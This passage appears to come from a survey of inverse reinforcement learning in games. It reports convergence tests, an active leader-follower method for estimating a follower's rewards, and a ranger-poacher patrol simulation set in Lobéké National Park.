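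A third test used a game with six steps, four states and two features. Increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 cut the error in behaviour by two thirds, about as much as the theory predicts. The error in the rewards fell by only about 40%, and by 8% when the sample doubled from 50,000 to 100,000. Liao and colleagues conclude that their method is statistically consistent, but the reward errors don't yet show convergence to zero. All these tests also used features that were correct by construction, which an analyst of real drivers can't take for granted.

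Changes that opponents make on their own can mislead an analyst, because whatever caused them may also affect the agent being studied. If the second driver brakes more often in the rain, the first may also drive differently because of the rain. An analyst who controls one of the agents can avoid this by changing its policy deliberately. In the active method of Bergerault and colleagues, the leader first tries a planned range of policies. After each further response, it re-estimates the follower's weights and chooses the next policy as the one whose response should be most informative. They prove that the leader's loss falls as $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ such responses, and that no method can achieve a faster rate on the hardest games. The guarantee requires the initial phase of planned policies to grow exponentially with the follower's consistency, because a follower who almost always makes the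 same choice reveals little about the alternatives.

The active method was tested on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, in which rangers choose among 23 patrol routes and poachers among 23 places. The poachers' reward had three features: how well the patrols cover a place, how valuable the place is, and the product of the two. For the rangers' objective used in training, the active method did about as well as one that observed poachers responding to an already optimal patrol. But averaged over ten new objectives for the rangers, chosen to be as different from each other as possible, it outperformed both that method and patrols chosen at random, whether the random patrols stayed the same or changed every time.

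The simulated poachers respond to each patrol policy without thinking about later rounds. Real poachers who knew that the rangers were learning from their behaviour could avoid their favourite places for a while, and the rangers would then underestimate how much the poachers valued those places.
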